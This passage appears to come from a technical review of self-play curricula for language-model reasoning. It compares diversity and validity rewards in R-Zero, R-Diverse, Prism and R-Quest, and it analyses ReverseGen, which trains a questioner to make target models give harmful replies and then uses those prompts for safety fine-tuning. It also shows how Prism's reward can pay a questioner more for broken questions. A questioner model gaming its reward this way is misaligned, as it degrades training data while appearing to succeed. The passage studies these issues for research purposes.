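A diversity bonus can favour broken questions because a contradiction or an irrelevant condition makes a question unusual. R-Diverse's skill measure can't detect these flaws, since its prompt is written so that the coding model infers what a flawed question probably meant. In one of its published examples, a mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color from a palette of 10 colors". Taken literally, this is impossible, but Li, He and colleagues treat it as an ordinary colouring problem.

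Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, tries to prevent the problem by multiplying the novelty bonus by a difficulty score. The system, Prism, divides mathematics into 128 regions, based on embeddings of about 12,500 existing competition problems, and tracks how often the questioner visits each one. If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, and *v* is the number of visits to the question's region divided by the average for all regions, the reward is

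max(0, 1 − |*p* − 0.75| / 0.4) × (1 + 5e^(−*v*)),

or zero if *p* is below 0.5 or above 0.9.

A sound question with a *p* of 0.75 in a region with three times the average number of visits gets a reward of 1 × (1 + 5e⁻³) = 1.25. A broken question in an unvisited region gets 0.625 × 6 = 3.75 if 60 per cent of the answers are the same wrong guess. Mishra writes that unsolvable questions get no reward, but the formula guarantees this only when no guess makes up half of the answers. Prism scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on AMC problems and 3.68 higher on Minerva Math. It also restarts the questioner from the newest answerer in every round, so the bonus may not explain the whole gain.

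Many of R-Zero's questions were invalid. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5 per cent of a sample valid in the first round and 39.5 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero's agreement filter lowered the valid share further, to 27.6 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed it. Li, Huang and colleagues then trained one copy of the 4B model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The copy trained with the repaired questions averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the other.

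R-Quest checks validity before novelty. It first trains the answerer to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. If more than half of the answerer's nine replies to a new question are "INVALID", the questioner gets a negative reward. Otherwise, a frozen copy of the starting model compares the question with eight others from the batch, and the reward is cancelled if any of them has the same type of task. Questions of rarer types are therefore more likely to keep their reward. If 10 per cent of the batch shares a question's type, its chance of passing is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if 30 per cent of the batch does.

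After ten rounds on the 4B model, R-Quest was 5.75 points above the starting average, while R-Zero was 11.57 points below it. However, R-Quest compares questions only within a batch, so its questioner could still return to question types from earlier rounds. Adding R-Diverse's memory after the validity check would be a sensible next experiment.

### Seeds, documents and other models

Adding outside examples to the prompt is one of the easiest ways to widen the range of topics. Yu and colleagues gave a model prompts that drew on a whole set of 175 existing tasks, and its queries had a Vendi score of 29.1, against 12.0 for the best model without examples. Expanding a few examples at a time left the queries closer to the originals. The researchers measured only the range of topics and did not check the queries for correctness or train a model on them.

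Examples also introduce bias. Mishra notes that R-Few, which shows the questioner a small pool of human-labelled problems, delays the plateau but shifts the questions towards the topics people chose. Using documents, as SPICE does, can widen the range of subjects as well as supply answers, but documents take more work to prepare.

Using several model families costs more, and there is less evidence for it. Yu and colleagues found that different models, given no examples, wrote queries in noticeably different areas of the embedding space. Pooling these queries should therefore cover more topics, but Yu and colleagues didn't test whether it trains a better answerer. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) had several models compete on MATH problems. Every pool size beat the single-model baseline of 0.857, and a pool of six did best. The replies kept a varied vocabulary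 throughout training, but their methods may not have stayed varied. Another option is to train separate copies of a model for separate roles, as in Multiagent Finetuning, but this requires keeping several sets of weights.

Outside examples and vocabulary dropout suit a first attempt because they are easy to add to an existing game. R-Diverse needs an extra coding model and an encoder, but reports that a round took six hours, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero, partly because of other software improvements. R-Quest needs a strong outside model for its initial labels and more replies per question.

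### Whether an opponent creates variety

Competition can preserve variety that helps a player win, but it doesn't reward any other kind. In rock, paper, scissors, if one player always plays rock, its opponent learns paper. The first player then learns scissors, and the opponent learns rock. All three strategies appear over time, but a player's data from any one round contain only one. If a player instead trains against an even mixture of past opponents, no move does better than another, so training doesn't push it to specialise. But in a game with one best move, a larger pool of opponents still leads to that move.

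*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical overview, describes several ways to build such a pool. *Fictitious self-play* draws opponents evenly from all earlier versions. *League training* adds players trained specifically to beat the main ones. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) favours recent versions, which keeps the competition strong but reduces the variety of old strategies. All of these methods require storing and running old models.

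Old versions also help less if they all play the same way. *PopGen* (2026) reports a test in which two simulated agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. The researchers ran self-play five times, producing four agents each time. The agents used all four landmarks in only one run, and in another they all chose the same one. In a cooking game, saved versions from earlier in training differed in skill but had the same habits. These agents weren't language models, but a pool of language-model checkpoints could lack variety in the same way.

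*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) found that, in adversarial games between language agents, an agent used fewer different actions against very weak or very strong opponents, because one side could keep winning with a fixed strategy.

ReverseGen (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Forewarned Is Forearmed*) tests competitive pressure on a questioner more directly. The questioner learns from preference pairs in which a question that made a target model fail is preferred to one that the target handled well. The target stays fixed during this training. In the safety experiments, a failure was a harmful reply. The table compares questioners before this training with the same questioners after three rounds of it. Diversity is the average difference between questions in the set, and novelty is the share of questions that differ from those seen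 in training.

| Questioner and target | Failures | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, Vicuna-7B | 6.7% → 56.7% | 0.571 → 0.465 | 46.0% → 73.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | 5.4% → 87.8% | 0.610 → 0.614 | 35.4% → 46.2% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.5% → 10.4% | 0.571 → 0.712 | 46.0% → 34.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.5% → 8.5% | 0.610 → 0.799 | 35.4% → 2.4% |

Failures rose in every case, but variety had no consistent trend. In the last row, the questions differed more from one another, yet nearly all resembled earlier ones. Both measures compare only which words the questions contain, so they can't show how many weaknesses the questioner found. The system also removes near-duplicates before training, so competition wasn't the only source of variety.

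Training the questioner on failures was useful for safety training. Vicuna initially gave harmful replies to 10.94 per cent of requests on average across three tests. This fell to 0.66 per cent after fine-tuning on safe replies to prompts from the Llama questioner trained on failures, and to 2.17 per cent with prompts from the questioner that hadn't trained on them. The method had little benefit in mathematics, where it lowered the answerer's score on GSM8K from 81.44 to 80.93 and raised it on GSM-Plus from 59.00 to 59.31.

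Competition has also had mixed effects on diversity in other games. Self-RedTeam's attacker wrote more varied prompts when its defender kept learning, but R-Zero's questions became more repetitive while both models trained, and the negotiation dialogues and Adversarial Arena's attacks also became less varied. A learning opponent seems to help only if it fixes the weakness it has just shown. If it learns the wrong answer or memorises only one wording, the questioner can keep exploiting the same weakness.

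### Finding out whether a weakness is new

One of ReverseGen's published mathematics questions asks how many students study both physics and chemistry, and another asks for the length of a room with a given perimeter. The target model failed both because it turned the stated relationships into the wrong equations. A diversity measure based on topic would place these questions far apart, although practice on one might help with the other.

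A developer can start by grouping failures by the first mistaken step. Suppose the answerer fails 100 questions, and in 90 of them, about coats, rents and wages, its first mistake is applying a percentage to the wrong base. The developer trains one copy of the answerer on corrected solutions to ten of those 90 questions and a second copy on ten unrelated questions, to measure how much any extra training helps. The developer then tests both copies on the remaining 80. If the first copy solves 70 and the second solves only 15, most of the failures share one weakness.

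The repaired copy can then screen the next round for repeats of the old weakness, which are the failures it no longer makes. Any failures that remain are candidates for a new weakness, once a verifier or a person has confirmed that the questions are sound and the expected answers are correct.
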